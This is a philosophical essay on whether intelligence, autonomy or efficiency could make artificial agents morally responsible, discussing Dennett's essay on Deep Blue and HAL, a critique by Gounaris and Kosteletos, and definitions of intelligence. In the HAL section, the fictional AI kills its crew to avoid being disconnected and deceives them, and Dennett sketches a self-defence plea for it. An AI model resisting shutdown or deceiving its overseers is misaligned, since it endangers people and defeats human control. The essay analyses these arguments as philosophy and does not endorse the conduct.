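# Intelligence, autonomy and efficiency as conditions of moral responsibility in artificial agents

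## What moral responsibility is and how a proposed condition is tested

To be morally responsible for an act is to be open to praise or blame for it. People hold normal adult humans responsible, but generally not animals or very young children, who seem to lack the powers and capacities that responsibility requires, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry. Artificial agents are computer programs and robots that pursue goals without a person directing each step. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades over whether such agents could themselves be responsible for what they do, or whether responsibility always falls on the people who design, sell and use them.

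Three features of machines might seem to favour the first answer. Some machines are intelligent, in the sense that they can achieve complex goals. Some are autonomous, at least in the sense that they run without step-by-step human control. Some are very efficient, in the sense that they get a great deal done for the time and energy they use. Alkis Gounaris and George Kosteletos framed the question in these terms in a sceptical reply to Daniel Dennett's essay on the fictional computer HAL and the chess computer Deep Blue. Testing whether any of these features makes a machine responsible requires some agreement on what "responsible" means, because the word has several meanings in English.

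### One accident, several responsibilities

Suppose that a delivery robot, carrying groceries along a pavement, swerves to avoid a dog and knocks down a pedestrian, who breaks her wrist.

The robot is causally responsible for the injury because its swerve made her fall. Causal responsibility does not imply fault, since a patch of ice can be causally responsible for a broken wrist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion he had no reason to expect. He caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that he is to blame.

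Responsibility can also come with a role. The company that runs the robots employs a supervisor who watches them on screens, and she is responsible for stopping any robot that is heading for someone. This means that it is her job, even on days when nothing goes wrong. A dispatcher could also say that robot 12 is responsible for the streets north of the river, and nobody would conclude that the robot deserves blame for a late delivery.

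Legal liability is also distinct from moral responsibility. The law sometimes imposes liability without fault, so the company might have to pay for the wrist even if nobody in it was careless. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, gives examples from criminal law. A man can be guilty of being found drunk in a highway although police officers carried him there. A person can be guilty of letting polluting matter into controlled water although he neither knew nor could reasonably have known that he was doing it. Duff thinks such convictions are unjust, which makes sense only if a person can be legally guilty but morally blameless. A person can also be morally to blame without being guilty of a crime. Someone who breaks a vase through mere carelessness is to blame for it, but has not committed criminal damage, because that offence requires him to have acted intentionally, knowingly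 or recklessly.

The moral question is whether anyone is open to blame for the broken wrist. It might be the supervisor, if she was reading her phone, or an engineer who skipped a test, or nobody. Real cases can be just as hard to settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* entry describes the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and overconfidence in the software all played a part, and Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to place the blame on any single person. Everyone could agree that the machine was among the causes of the deaths and still not know whether anyone was to blame. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine acts so unpredictably that no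 human seems to meet the conditions for blame.

### Agents, patients and persons

A being can be responsible for a particular act only if it is the kind of being that can be responsible for acts in general. Such a being is a moral agent. A moral patient is a being that can be wronged, whether or not it can do wrong. The pedestrian is both. The robot's owners could wrong a baby in a pram, but the baby can't yet do wrong, so it is only a patient.

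The reverse case, an agent that is not a patient, is harder to find among living things, and artificial systems are the obvious candidates. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, describe a proposal by Floridi and Sanders for a "mind-less morality", on which a system is a moral agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without immediate outside influence, and adapts how it does so in light of the results. A robot could meet that standard without having any experiences. It could then do wrong, although on many views nobody could wrong it. Some ethical theories rule out this combination. Behdadi and Munthe point out that if moral agency is itself a criterion for moral consideration, the question of whether a robot is an agent already includes the question of its moral status.

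They also complain that confusion over key terms makes it unclear whether participants in the debate are answering the same question. Some authors, for example, allow for moral agents that are not morally responsible for anything. On the stricter usage, a machine that could never be blameworthy is not a moral agent, however much harm or good it does.

The term "person" is used even more loosely. In philosophy it usually means a being with full moral standing and capacities such as reason and self-awareness. In law it means anything that can hold rights and duties, including companies. A newborn is a legal person but not a moral agent. A legislature could make the delivery robot a legal person, perhaps so that it could hold insurance, without making it any more blameworthy for the injured wrist.

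### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually give two conditions for being responsible for a particular act. The agent must have had enough control over the act and must have known what she was doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) calls these conditions "individually necessary and jointly sufficient". *Responsibility without consciousness* (Lacey, 2015) traces the idea from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart back at least to Aristotle.

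Duff illustrates the control and knowledge conditions with a Ming vase. If a child runs down the hall and knocks a visitor into the vase, the visitor has no control over breaking it. If someone has just put the vase behind a door and the visitor opens the door, he has control over what he does but no way of knowing that it will break the vase. He is not to blame in either case.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates what an agent must know to be blameworthy with a case in which John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John seems blameworthy only if he was aware of what he was doing (starting the treadmill with Mary on it, as opposed to turning on a light), of its moral significance, and of its likely consequences. Some philosophers add that he must have believed he had an alternative. Philosophers also disagree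 about what awareness of moral significance requires. Some hold that John must believe the act is wrong, and others that he need only be aware of the features that make it wrong, such as the fact that it will hurt Mary. A delivery robot that represents a pedestrian's likely injury but has no concept of wrongness would not meet the first requirement, though it might meet the second if representing a fact is enough for being aware of it.

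"Knowledge" is also too strong a word for what the condition requires. The philosopher Gideon Rosen imagines that Dorfman poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. Dorfman does not know that the powder is arsenic, because his evidence is bad and he merely happens to be right. He is still exactly as blameworthy as if he had known. Ignorance does not always excuse an agent either. If John threw away the gym's instruction booklet unread, he may be to blame for not knowing what the button did, and therefore for the harm to Mary's arm. Some authors have concluded from puzzles in this area that responsibility needs no separate knowledge condition, but Montminy (2021) argues in *Defending the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* that it does.

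Control is also hard to define. It requires more than the absence of force, because a brainwashed person may do just what he chooses and still not seem responsible. One influential proposal understands control as reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons for acting and to act differently when the reasons differ.

### What blame responds to

Control and knowledge determine when blame is fitting, but they don't explain what blame is. Much of the later discussion starts from Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson observes that if someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but I will feel a certain kind of resentment only in the second case. He calls resentment, gratitude and forgiveness reactive attitudes. They are responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that other people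 show in their actions, and they reflect our demand that others treat us with a reasonable degree of regard.

On this account, a plea can deflect resentment in two ways. "He was pushed" and "He didn't know" show that the man who trod on the hand did not fail in regard in this instance, but still treat him as a fully responsible agent. "He's only a child" means that the demand for regard does not apply to him at all. Philosophers now call the first kind of plea an excuse and the second an exemption. We tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude towards someone exempt, and see them as something to manage, treat or train. With such a person, he remarks, "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him".

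The pedestrian may well kick the robot, but if Strawson is right, to say that the robot is to blame is to say that it showed her too little regard. It can't have done that unless it is capable of regard. A sensor fault would excuse the robot only if it is the kind of thing that can be blamed; otherwise the fault just explains what happened.

One objection to Strawson is that if our reactions determine who is responsible, a community's habits of blame seem beyond criticism, and a public that came to resent robots would make them responsible. R. Jay Wallace, who defends a view like Strawson's, replies that the practice of blaming includes norms of fairness, so particular reactions can be mistaken by the practice's own standards.

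The older rival view is forward-looking. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that the question of who is responsible is the question of whom we should punish or reward for punishment and reward to work. On that view, a learning system whose behaviour changes under penalties would already seem to have a fair claim to be responsible, as would a dog. Wallace objects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that this leaves out the attitude in blame, which is directed at the wrongdoer for a past act. We can have excellent reasons to correct something without having grounds to resent it.

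We can make more than one kind of judgement about a past act. The fuller 2021 text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry sets out a distinction that Gary Watson introduced in 1996. An act is attributable to an agent when it reflects her own values and so shows her to be, say, cruel or generous. She is accountable for it when others may also demand better of her and react against her for falling short. Watson separates the two on grounds of fairness. If a man's upbringing made it overwhelmingly difficult for him to develop respect for others, he may act from cruelty that is really his own, and it may still be unfair to hold him fully to account. David Shoemaker later added answerability, which concerns the agent's judgements about what was worth doing, roughly what someone asks for with "why did you do that?"

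Duff uses "answerability" differently, for the stage at which we may call on a person to explain a harm, with blame following only if the explanation fails. Attributionists such as T. M. Scanlon hold that blame is appropriate, without further conditions, if the act is attributable to the agent in the right way. These differences matter for the robot. We might be able to explain in detail from its logs why it swerved. But whether it is answerable in Shoemaker's sense depends on whether it judged anything to be worth doing, and even complete logs could leave that unsettled.

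### Counterexamples and combinations

A property is necessary for responsibility if nothing can be responsible without it, and sufficient if everything that has it is responsible. Each claim covers all cases, so one sound counterexample refutes it. A being that has the property but is not responsible shows that the property is not sufficient, and a responsible being that lacks it shows that it is not necessary.

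Harry Frankfurt's 1969 example challenges the claim that the ability to do otherwise is necessary for moral responsibility. Jones is deciding whether to do something, and Black, who wants him to do it, will interfere with his deliberation if he wavers. Jones does it on his own, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Susan Wolf uses the example of JoJo to question whether acting on values one endorses is sufficient for responsibility. JoJo is raised by a sadistic dictator and becomes one himself. He fully endorses the desires he acts on, but he cannot properly see that what he does is wrong. Wolf doubts that it is fair to hold him responsible.

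Neither example has settled the argument. Frankfurt's critics ask how Black could know in advance what Jones will do unless the outcome was already determined. If it was, those who think determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that Jones is responsible. Attributionists may still blame JoJo. A counterexample works only if both sides judge the case alike, and with machines they usually disagree about that judgment. For example, declaring a brilliant robot blameless will not persuade an opponent who blames the robot that intelligence is insufficient for responsibility.

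Properties that are each insufficient for responsibility can be sufficient together. The visitor who was knocked into the vase might have known it was there, but he had no control over his movements. The visitor who opened the door had that control but lacked the knowledge. Neither condition is enough alone, but on the standard view the two together are. Similarly, if intelligence (I), autonomy (A) and efficiency (E) are each insufficient for responsibility (R), the three together may still be sufficient, because (I ∧ A ∧ E) → R can hold even when I → R, A → R and E → R all fail. Refuting the combined claim takes a single being that has all three properties and is not responsible. To show that the combination is not necessary, it is enough that a responsible being can lack one of the three.

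### Degrees, thresholds and evidence

Intelligence, autonomy and efficiency all come in degrees, which complicates the method. If nobody would blame an intelligent program, a defender of the condition can say that the program is not intelligent enough. This reply is fair, but the defender must then set a threshold and explain why crossing it matters. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza take on this task for reasons-responsiveness. They cannot require an agent to respond to every sufficient reason, since ordinary wrongdoers do not. Requiring a response to only one reason would be too weak, because someone who would refuse a basketball ticket at a thousand dollars but buy it at two thousand would qualify. They settle on a middle degree, at which the reasons the agent recognizes form an understandable pattern. Responsibility may also come in degrees. Some philosophers hold that psychopaths,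 with their limited grasp of moral considerations, are responsible to some extent and in certain ways.

What responsibility is is also a separate question from how to tell whether a being has it, just as a fever is evidence of an infection but is not the infection itself. The two questions are easy to confuse when discussing minds, because nobody observes another's intentions directly. Behdadi and Munthe describe two conclusions drawn from this fact. Floridi and Sanders conclude that moral agency involves only observable features. Johansson keeps the traditional requirement of inner states but proposes that we treat whatever shows the usual signs as if it had them. This proposal is advice about what to do under uncertainty and does not change what agency is.

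Johansson's advice is more reliable for people than for machines. If a cyclist knocks someone down, then turns pale, apologises and offers to pay, these reactions are good signs of regard because in humans they usually come from it. An apology from a delivery robot is weaker evidence, because an engineer can fit the robot with a recording that plays whenever the bumper registers a hit.

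## Dennett on Deep Blue and HAL

Dennett (1997), in *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?*, asked whether HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spacecraft in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was guilty of murder. The MIT Press Reader republished the essay as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020). In the film, two of the astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, suspect that HAL is malfunctioning and discuss disconnecting it. HAL kills Poole and three hibernating crew members, and Bowman then disconnects it.

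### A guilty mind and a chess win

Dennett starts with a real case from 1981, in which a malfunctioning robotic arm at a Kawasaki plant in Japan pushed a repairman against a milling machine, which crushed him. The man had not followed the instructions for shutting the arm down. Machines often kill workers, and Dennett thinks a Philadelphia newspaper reported this case only because people imagine that a robot might have a mind, and so might be capable of murder as well as homicide.

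English and American law requires *mens rea*, a guilty mind, for murder. The definition Dennett quotes lists purpose, belief and negligence as culpable states. It does not mention remorse or any other emotion. A cold-blooded killer is no less guilty for feeling nothing, and Dennett says Spock, the famously unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, would easily satisfy the requirement. He adds that many computer programs already have states of purpose and belief.

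Dennett's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. While Kasparov was attacking its king, Deep Blue calculated that it had time to capture a stray pawn elsewhere on the board. According to Dennett, neither the grandmasters watching nor Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers, would have dared to consider the move.

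Dennett calls Deep Blue an intentional system, which means that we can predict and explain its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it acts rationally on them. In an earlier paper, *Conditions of Personhood*, he says that a chess computer qualifies simply because treating it this way works, not because it "really and truly has beliefs". A potted ivy also qualifies, in a very small way, since we can predict that it will grow around a corner by saying that it "wants" the light. Nobody holds an ivy responsible for anything, so being an intentional system can't be enough for moral responsibility.

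Dennett thinks Deep Blue clearly has the best claim to the credit for beating Kasparov in the first game. We may congratulate Campbell, his colleague Feng-hsiung Hsu and the rest of the IBM team, but only as we might congratulate Kasparov's teachers and parents when he wins. However hard his teachers and parents trained him, it was Kasparov who beat Deep Blue in the match as a whole. Likewise, the designers did not beat Kasparov in the first game, because they did not find the winning moves.

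Dennett discusses credit rather than blame because Deep Blue cannot do anything blameworthy. It cannot consider cheating, and since it can only play chess, it has no other way to do wrong. He then says that being the responsible opponent in a chess game "is not good enough, surely, for full moral responsibility".

### What Deep Blue lacks

A grandmaster might deliberately lose a game to save a life or keep a promise, and we might blame one who refused to. Deep Blue could not face that choice, because it has no information about lives or promises. To face it, Dennett says, Deep Blue would need far richer perception and would have to divide its time among many projects. To do that well, it would have to monitor its own thinking for ruts, oversights and dead ends, which means having beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires.

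Dennett calls this capacity higher-order intentionality. He considers it "a necessary precondition for moral responsibility" and sees little sign of it in Deep Blue. The program avoids searching the same line of play twice, but its designers built that in as a fixed policy. It can't notice, criticise or change the parameters that guide its search. Dennett says that adding such abilities would make it a radically different sort of agent.

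This explains why higher-order states would be useful to a busier Deep Blue, but not why responsibility requires them. For that, Dennett's 1996 draft of *Did HAL Commit Murder?* refers the reader to *Conditions of Personhood*, whose argument draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Dennett argues there that I am responsible for an action only if I was aware of it as the action it was, because only then am I in a special position to say what I was doing and why. Only a being that can give and hear reasons can be argued into or out of a course of action. Dennett concludes that if someone is incapable of listening to reason on some matter, we cannot hold him responsible for it.

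Desires about desires become relevant when a person directs this questioning at herself. A smoker who wishes she did not want cigarettes can try to change what she wants with arguments, threats and bribes, much as she would with somebody else. Dennett takes the importance of such desires from Harry Frankfurt and says that acting on them requires genuine self-consciousness.

Simpler higher-order states are common in nature. Some birds that nest near the ground pretend to have a broken wing, which lures predators away. We can explain this as an attempt to give the predator a false belief, and Dennett accepts that this makes the bird a second-order intentional system. The bird therefore has a simple form of the higher-order states that Deep Blue lacks, yet it is no more open to blame than Deep Blue. The paper therefore adds further conditions, including language and a special kind of consciousness.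 Dennett does not call even the full list sufficient, because he regards the conditions as ideals that real beings only approximate and thinks any threshold would be arbitrary.

HAL seems to go well beyond the bird, and Dennett cites several of its lines as expressions of higher-order states. When HAL says "I don't think I've ever seen anything quite like this before", Dennett takes it to be noticing that something is new, which requires a more elaborate memory than just reacting to something new. HAL also reports a suspicion about the mission that it can't get rid of, and says some stories are "difficult to put out of my mind". Dennett compares these to the obtrusive thoughts that distract people. HAL later assures Dave that it still has "the greatest enthusiasm and confidence in the mission", which might be sincere or a desperate ploy. Dennett says that a being able to mean such a thing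 might also say it without meaning it, so higher-order intentionality makes deceit possible.

The lines are weak evidence by themselves, since a programmer could have stored them all as recordings, like the delivery robot's apology. Dennett sets a stricter test in an earlier paper, where he argues that we should ascribe higher-order states only when simpler ones can't explain the behaviour, and that the best cases are new deceptions that no instinct or habit accounts for. HAL might pass this test, because Arthur C. Clarke's novel describes it as damaged by a conflict between truth and the concealment of truth, and hiding something from two intelligent people for weeks takes some grasp of what they believe.

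A moral agent also needs to know about the human world. Dennett lists seven ways something like HAL might come to exist. They range from a man hidden behind the controls to Clarke's version, which never had a body, and include a brain in a vat and a software copy of somebody's mind. He bets on a machine like Cog, a humanoid robot then under construction at MIT, whose builders planned to give it a kind of childhood among people.

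Dennett thinks HAL needs a childhood only for practical reasons. After one HAL had learned enough, engineers could make thousands of copies of it, and in principle somebody could write the same information by hand. A HAL with an invented past would have the same abilities and dispositions as one with a real past, so Dennett gives it the same moral standing. Anyone who thinks responsibility depends on how an agent acquired its values will object to this.

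The past, real or invented, is meant to supply "a necessary modicum of understanding or empathy about the human condition". Dennett asks for only a modicum because we hold many people responsible who are bad at imagining themselves in someone else's position, and he gives the example of the male chauvinist who can't see women as people. Susan Wolf might ask for more, since she doubts that the morally blind JoJo is responsible. The word "or" in Dennett's phrase also leaves it unclear whether HAL must feel anything for people, or only know what their lives are like. Dennett presumably thinks knowledge is enough, since he accepts Spock.

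### The case for HAL's defence

Having granted HAL's agency for the sake of the story, Dennett considers the grounds on which we excuse people, starting with insanity. HAL says "I'm afraid" as Dave disconnects it. Its programmers might just have given it stock phrases, or they might have built in states that function as emotions by shifting its attention and setting its priorities. Dennett cites Antonio Damasio's research on people with brain damage as evidence that practical thinking in real time depends on such states. Deep Blue could manage without them because chess is so limited. But a HAL that had them could suffer something like an emotional breakdown, from a blown fuse or from the stress of the mission. Dennett says this diagnosis should justify a verdict of diminished responsibility, as it does for a human. As with the delivery robot's sensor fault, the plea makes sense only if HAL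 can be blamed in the first place.

HAL might instead resemble a brainwashed prisoner or a cult member. Clarke writes that HAL was "trained for his mission", and training usually makes human students more responsible, whereas brainwashing makes its victims less so. Dennett distinguishes the two by whether the agent can still think for itself, meaning that it can still respond to new evidence and rational persuasion. This is close to what Fischer and Ravizza call reasons-responsiveness.

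The only sign that HAL has lost this ability is that it made a mistake, although its makers claimed its series was incapable of error. Dennett finds this evidence weak. HAL's programming is heuristic. It takes shortcuts through problems too large to search completely, and any such shortcut can fail. He quotes Alan Turing's remark from 1946 that if a machine is expected to be infallible, "it cannot also be intelligent".

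Duress is a different kind of excuse, because it applies to agents whose reason is working well. Someone who kills in self-defence has an overwhelmingly good reason. Speaking as HAL's imaginary counsel, Dennett argues that Dave committed assault, not murder, when he disabled HAL, because he removed the memory units without smashing them and left HAL in a reversible coma. HAL may not have understood this, as Clarke says it expected "an unimaginable state of unconsciousness". If it didn't, its ignorance might be excusable, and we might blame the trainers who failed to explain the difference.

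The defence has gaps. Dennett observes that someone who lets another person die out of fear for his own life is not a murderer, but HAL did more than let Poole die. The three crew members in hibernation were not threatening anybody. To defend HAL's killing of them, counsel would need Dennett's last argument, that HAL may have believed its disconnection would endanger the whole mission. In that case HAL faced the same dilemma as a human who thought the mission mattered more than anything else. Dennett asks what he would do if he believed that, but never says whether HAL is guilty. He ends with Clarke's description of HAL deciding to protect itself and continue alone.

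Dennett later became less keen on building anything like HAL, and in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (2019) he argued against creating conscious humanoid agents at all. According to *Consciousness Not Needed* (Conscious Entities, 2019), he worried partly that digital agents can copy themselves and restore backups, so threats of punishment would do little to deter them. The reversible coma he had used in discussing HAL had thus become a reason not to trust such machines.

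### The reconstruction by Gounaris and Kosteletos

In *Licensed to Kill*, Gounaris and Kosteletos find three arguments in Dennett's essay for treating machines as morally responsible: the arguments from equivalence, autonomy and excessive effectiveness. They focus mainly on autonomous weapons but intend their criticisms to apply to any AI system.

The argument from equivalence is that if Deep Blue stands to its designers as an athlete stands to a coach, the machine is responsible for the result. They object that this analogy assumes the likeness between human and machine that it is supposed to prove. Their account of Dennett is nearly right, but he uses the analogy to assign credit for a game and then says that moral responsibility requires more.

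The argument from autonomy that they attribute to Dennett is harder to find in his essay. They say that he appeals to HAL's autonomy and compares its programming with the way genes and experience "program" a human. Dennett doesn't use the word "autonomy" or make the comparison with genes in either the 1996 draft or the republished essay. The closest passage is the one on brainwashing, where an agent who loses the ability to be moved by reasons can be excused. That makes the ability a necessary condition of responsibility, whereas they present autonomy as one of Dennett's sufficient conditions. They also ask at what point outside influence becomes programming, but they don't discuss the answer this passage suggests.

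The argument from excessive effectiveness is the least accurate of the three. Gounaris and Kosteletos summarise it as the principle that we must hold an entity morally responsible for any action it performs with excessive effectiveness. They reply that nuclear weapons are also far more effective than their makers, and nobody blames a bomb. This refutes the principle, but Dennett did not hold it. In his account, Deep Blue deserves the credit because it found the moves. Gounaris and Kosteletos add that its designers would have lost to Kasparov within minutes, which is probably true but does not affect who deserves the credit. A pupil deserves credit for her win even if her coach is a much stronger player.

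The chapter also gets the direction of Dennett's claim about moral responsibility wrong. It attributes to him "if effective, then responsible", but he asserts "if responsible, then capable of higher-order intentionality", which leaves open whether anything with that capacity is responsible. The chapter does not discuss this condition, although the abstract of an earlier article, Gounaris (2020), in *Who's to blame when HAL kills again?*, mentions Dennett's "higher-order" conditions. The chapter is right that Dennett does not require remorse, but wrong to add that he does not care whether HAL understands what it is to be a moral person, since he asks for a modicum of understanding.

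Much of their challenge still stands after these corrections. Without the principle about effectiveness, the essay contains no argument that HAL is actually responsible. Dennett names some things that HAL would need and takes from Clarke the supposition that HAL has them. The chess game does not supply the missing argument either. Dennett moves from blame to credit by noting that we also assign responsibility to give praise, but a player can deserve credit for a win without deserving any moral praise.

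Gounaris and Kosteletos ask how anyone could know that a machine has mental states and a point of view of its own. The same question arises for Dennett's real conditions, such as beliefs about beliefs or a modicum of empathy, as much as for the ones they ascribe to him. Dennett half concedes this for emotions. He thinks HAL has something very like them, but on whether they are real he says, "who's to say?" For beliefs he has a reply, since on his view a system has them if attributing them to it reliably predicts and explains what it does. Gounaris and Kosteletos think this ignores whether the machine understands anything. They conclude that whether machines can be responsible is undecidable until philosophers have a better account of human cognition and artificial intelligence.

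## The difference between intelligence and cognition

Gounaris and Kosteletos criticize Dennett for ignoring understanding, and their criticism relies on a distinction they draw in a footnote between intelligence and cognition. They think we can call a machine intelligent without knowing whether it understands anything, because understanding belongs to cognition. They say most AI researchers miss this distinction.

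### Intelligence as performance

Gounaris and Kosteletos define intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals, a definition they take from the physicist Max Tegmark. The definition doesn't specify how many such goals a system must be able to achieve. Deep Blue could achieve one, winning at chess, and could do nothing else.

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, make breadth part of the definition. After surveying what psychologists had written, they settled on the idea that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula. An agent sends actions to an environment, which could be a game, a puzzle or a whole simulated world. It gets back observations and a reward, a number showing how well it is doing. Its goal is to collect as much reward as it can, up to a total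 of 1. Its intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

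Simple environments count for more because of Occam's razor. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in should prefer the simplest explanation that fits its observations. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10, although Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

Suppose there were only three environments. We can compare a simple program that learns which actions earn rewards with a perfect chess program that outputs chess moves in every environment. The figures are invented.

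| Environment | K | Weight | Simple learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of two buttons always pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Guess how a biased coin will land | 3 | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1024 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores 0.9/4 + 0.6/8 = 0.3. The chess program scores 1/1024, or about 0.001, so the learner is roughly 300 times as intelligent by this measure. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a program that only keeps a table of which actions have worked well. They say that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

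The ranking depends on the programming language used to measure K. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for any reasonable choice. But each bit added to K halves the weight. In a language with a one-bit command for chess, the weight of chess would be 1/2 and the chess program would win 0.5 to 0.3. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice "highly nontrivial". Nobody can compute K exactly in general, so Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition of intelligence and not as a practical test.

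In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how hard it was to generalise from that experience to the new tasks. He thinks skill itself is the wrong thing to measure, because designers who can supply unlimited knowledge or practice can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks, and it may still be helpless with a new one. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses this efficiency as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure the learning required. If two beginners start with the same knowledge and each play fifty rounds of an unfamiliar game, the one who plays better afterwards is more intelligent by this measure. *On a measure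 of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that this kind of efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence.

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter say that how a system gets its results doesn't matter, so a table that worked in enough environments would be highly intelligent by their definition. By Chollet's definition, it would have almost no intelligence, because somebody had to put in all the answers beforehand.

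None of these three definitions mentions understanding, though some of the psychologists' definitions that Legg and Hutter collected do. The American Psychological Association's includes the ability "to understand complex ideas", and a statement signed by 52 experts includes a similar ability. Legg and Hutter treat such capacities as possible causes of the performance they measure. They respond in the same way to the Chinese Room, John Searle's argument that a system could handle symbols correctly without understanding them. They argue that if understanding improves performance, Υ already partly measures it, and that if it makes no measurable difference, they aren't sure what the word means.

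This position is reasonable for people who want to build powerful machines, but it is less helpful for deciding whether someone is to blame. Pressing the wall button looks the same whether or not John knows that Mary is standing on the treadmill, but whether he is to blame depends on what he knows.

### What makes a process cognitive

Gounaris and Kosteletos define cognition as a being's ability to learn, perceive and understand, to make value judgments and decisions, and to give meaning to its world. They add that these processes need not be related to computing power. Some of these abilities look easy for a machine. A spam filter learns, at least in the engineer's sense, and a delivery robot's camera gives it something like perception. Understanding and giving meaning are harder, and theories of cognition differ over where understanding and meaning come from.

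On the classical view, cognition is computation over representations and can take place in any computational system, natural or artificial, so AI and cognitive science study the same thing. The delivery robot is cognitive if it builds a map of the pavement and plans a route, but a car's satnav then seems to be cognitive too. The *Introductory Note* to a collection on the philosophy of artificial intelligence lists the assumptions of this view that are now in dispute, including that a body and action are not crucial to cognition and that it makes no difference whether the system is alive.

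Some philosophers hold a stricter view, on which a representation is cognitive only if it has original content, meaning content that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. My belief that a car is coming has original content. A red octagon means "stop" only because people have agreed that it does, so its content is derived. The robot's software may contain a state labelled "pedestrian". If that state is about pedestrians only because an engineer chose the label, its content is also derived. But pedestrians reliably cause the state, and the state makes the robot brake, which on some theories of meaning is enough to make its content original.

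The enactive approach starts from living bodies. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) uses it to explain what an agent is, with a bacterium as the simplest example. To survive, the bacterium keeps adjusting itself to its surroundings, moving towards nutrients and away from harmful substances. Food is therefore good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it, whatever anybody else thinks, and enactivists believe that this is where meaning begins. A robot, by contrast, stops when its battery runs down, and someone else charges it.

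The enactive approach is the closest of these views to the phrase about a being that gives meaning to its world, but Gounaris and Kosteletos do not commit themselves to it. The choice of view matters for their scepticism because machine cognition is already common if the classical view is right, but no present machine has it if cognition requires a living body.

### Smith on judgment and Floridi on agency

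Fokas makes a similar distinction in *Can artificial intelligence reach human thought?*, arguing that defining intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals suits machines but misses the essence of human thought. The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith likewise distinguishes reckoning from judgment in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

Reckoning is calculation with representations, at which computers already excel. Judgment, for Smith, is deliberation that suits the actual situation and for which the thinker takes responsibility. To judge, a system has to distinguish its representations of the world from the world itself, and it has to care when the two disagree. Suppose the delivery robot's map shows an empty pavement and its camera detects a pram. The robot may correct the map because engineers wrote a routine that compares the map with the camera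 image. On Smith's view, this is still reckoning if being right or wrong about the pram doesn't matter to the robot.

Smith's standard for judgment is higher than Gounaris and Kosteletos's standard for cognition. A mouse perceives and learns, and things presumably have some meaning for it, but it doesn't take responsibility for its deliberations. A machine could therefore have cognition without judgment.

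Luciano Floridi describes AI as agency without intelligence. This doesn't contradict Tegmark, who defines intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals, because Floridi accepts that AI systems complete difficult tasks. He denies that they understand anything, as Formosa and colleagues explain when they quote him on ChatGPT. By "agency" he means something minimal, similar to the "mind-less" standard he proposed with Sanders, and by "intelligence" he means roughly what Gounaris and Kosteletos call cognition. Their remaining disagreement is that Floridi denies machines have cognition, while Gounaris and Kosteletos leave the question open.

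| | Term for getting results | Term for understanding what one is doing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gounaris and Kosteletos | intelligence | cognition |
| Legg and Hutter | intelligence | none; it counts only if it improves results |
| Smith | reckoning | judgment |
| Floridi | agency | intelligence |

The matches are loose, especially for Smith, whose "reckoning" describes how a system works more than how well it performs. Still, readers should check which column a writer has in mind before citing the claim that AI "has no intelligence" against someone who says it is intelligent.

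### Is intelligence a subset of cognition?

Gounaris and Kosteletos relate intelligence to cognition inconsistently. In one footnote they call intelligence "a sub-set of cognition". In another they say that being cognitive implies being intelligent, and that "smart" machines show intelligence, although whether they have cognition remains open.

The natural reading of "subset" is a claim about beings, that all intelligent things (I) are cognitive things (C), or I ⊆ C. Anyone who grants that a machine is intelligent must then also grant that it is cognitive, so its cognition can't remain an open question. The paper also claims that every cognitive being is intelligent, or C ⊆ I, which makes the problem worse. Together the two claims give I = C, so the AI researchers the paper criticises for equating intelligence with cognition would at least be right that exactly the same things have both.

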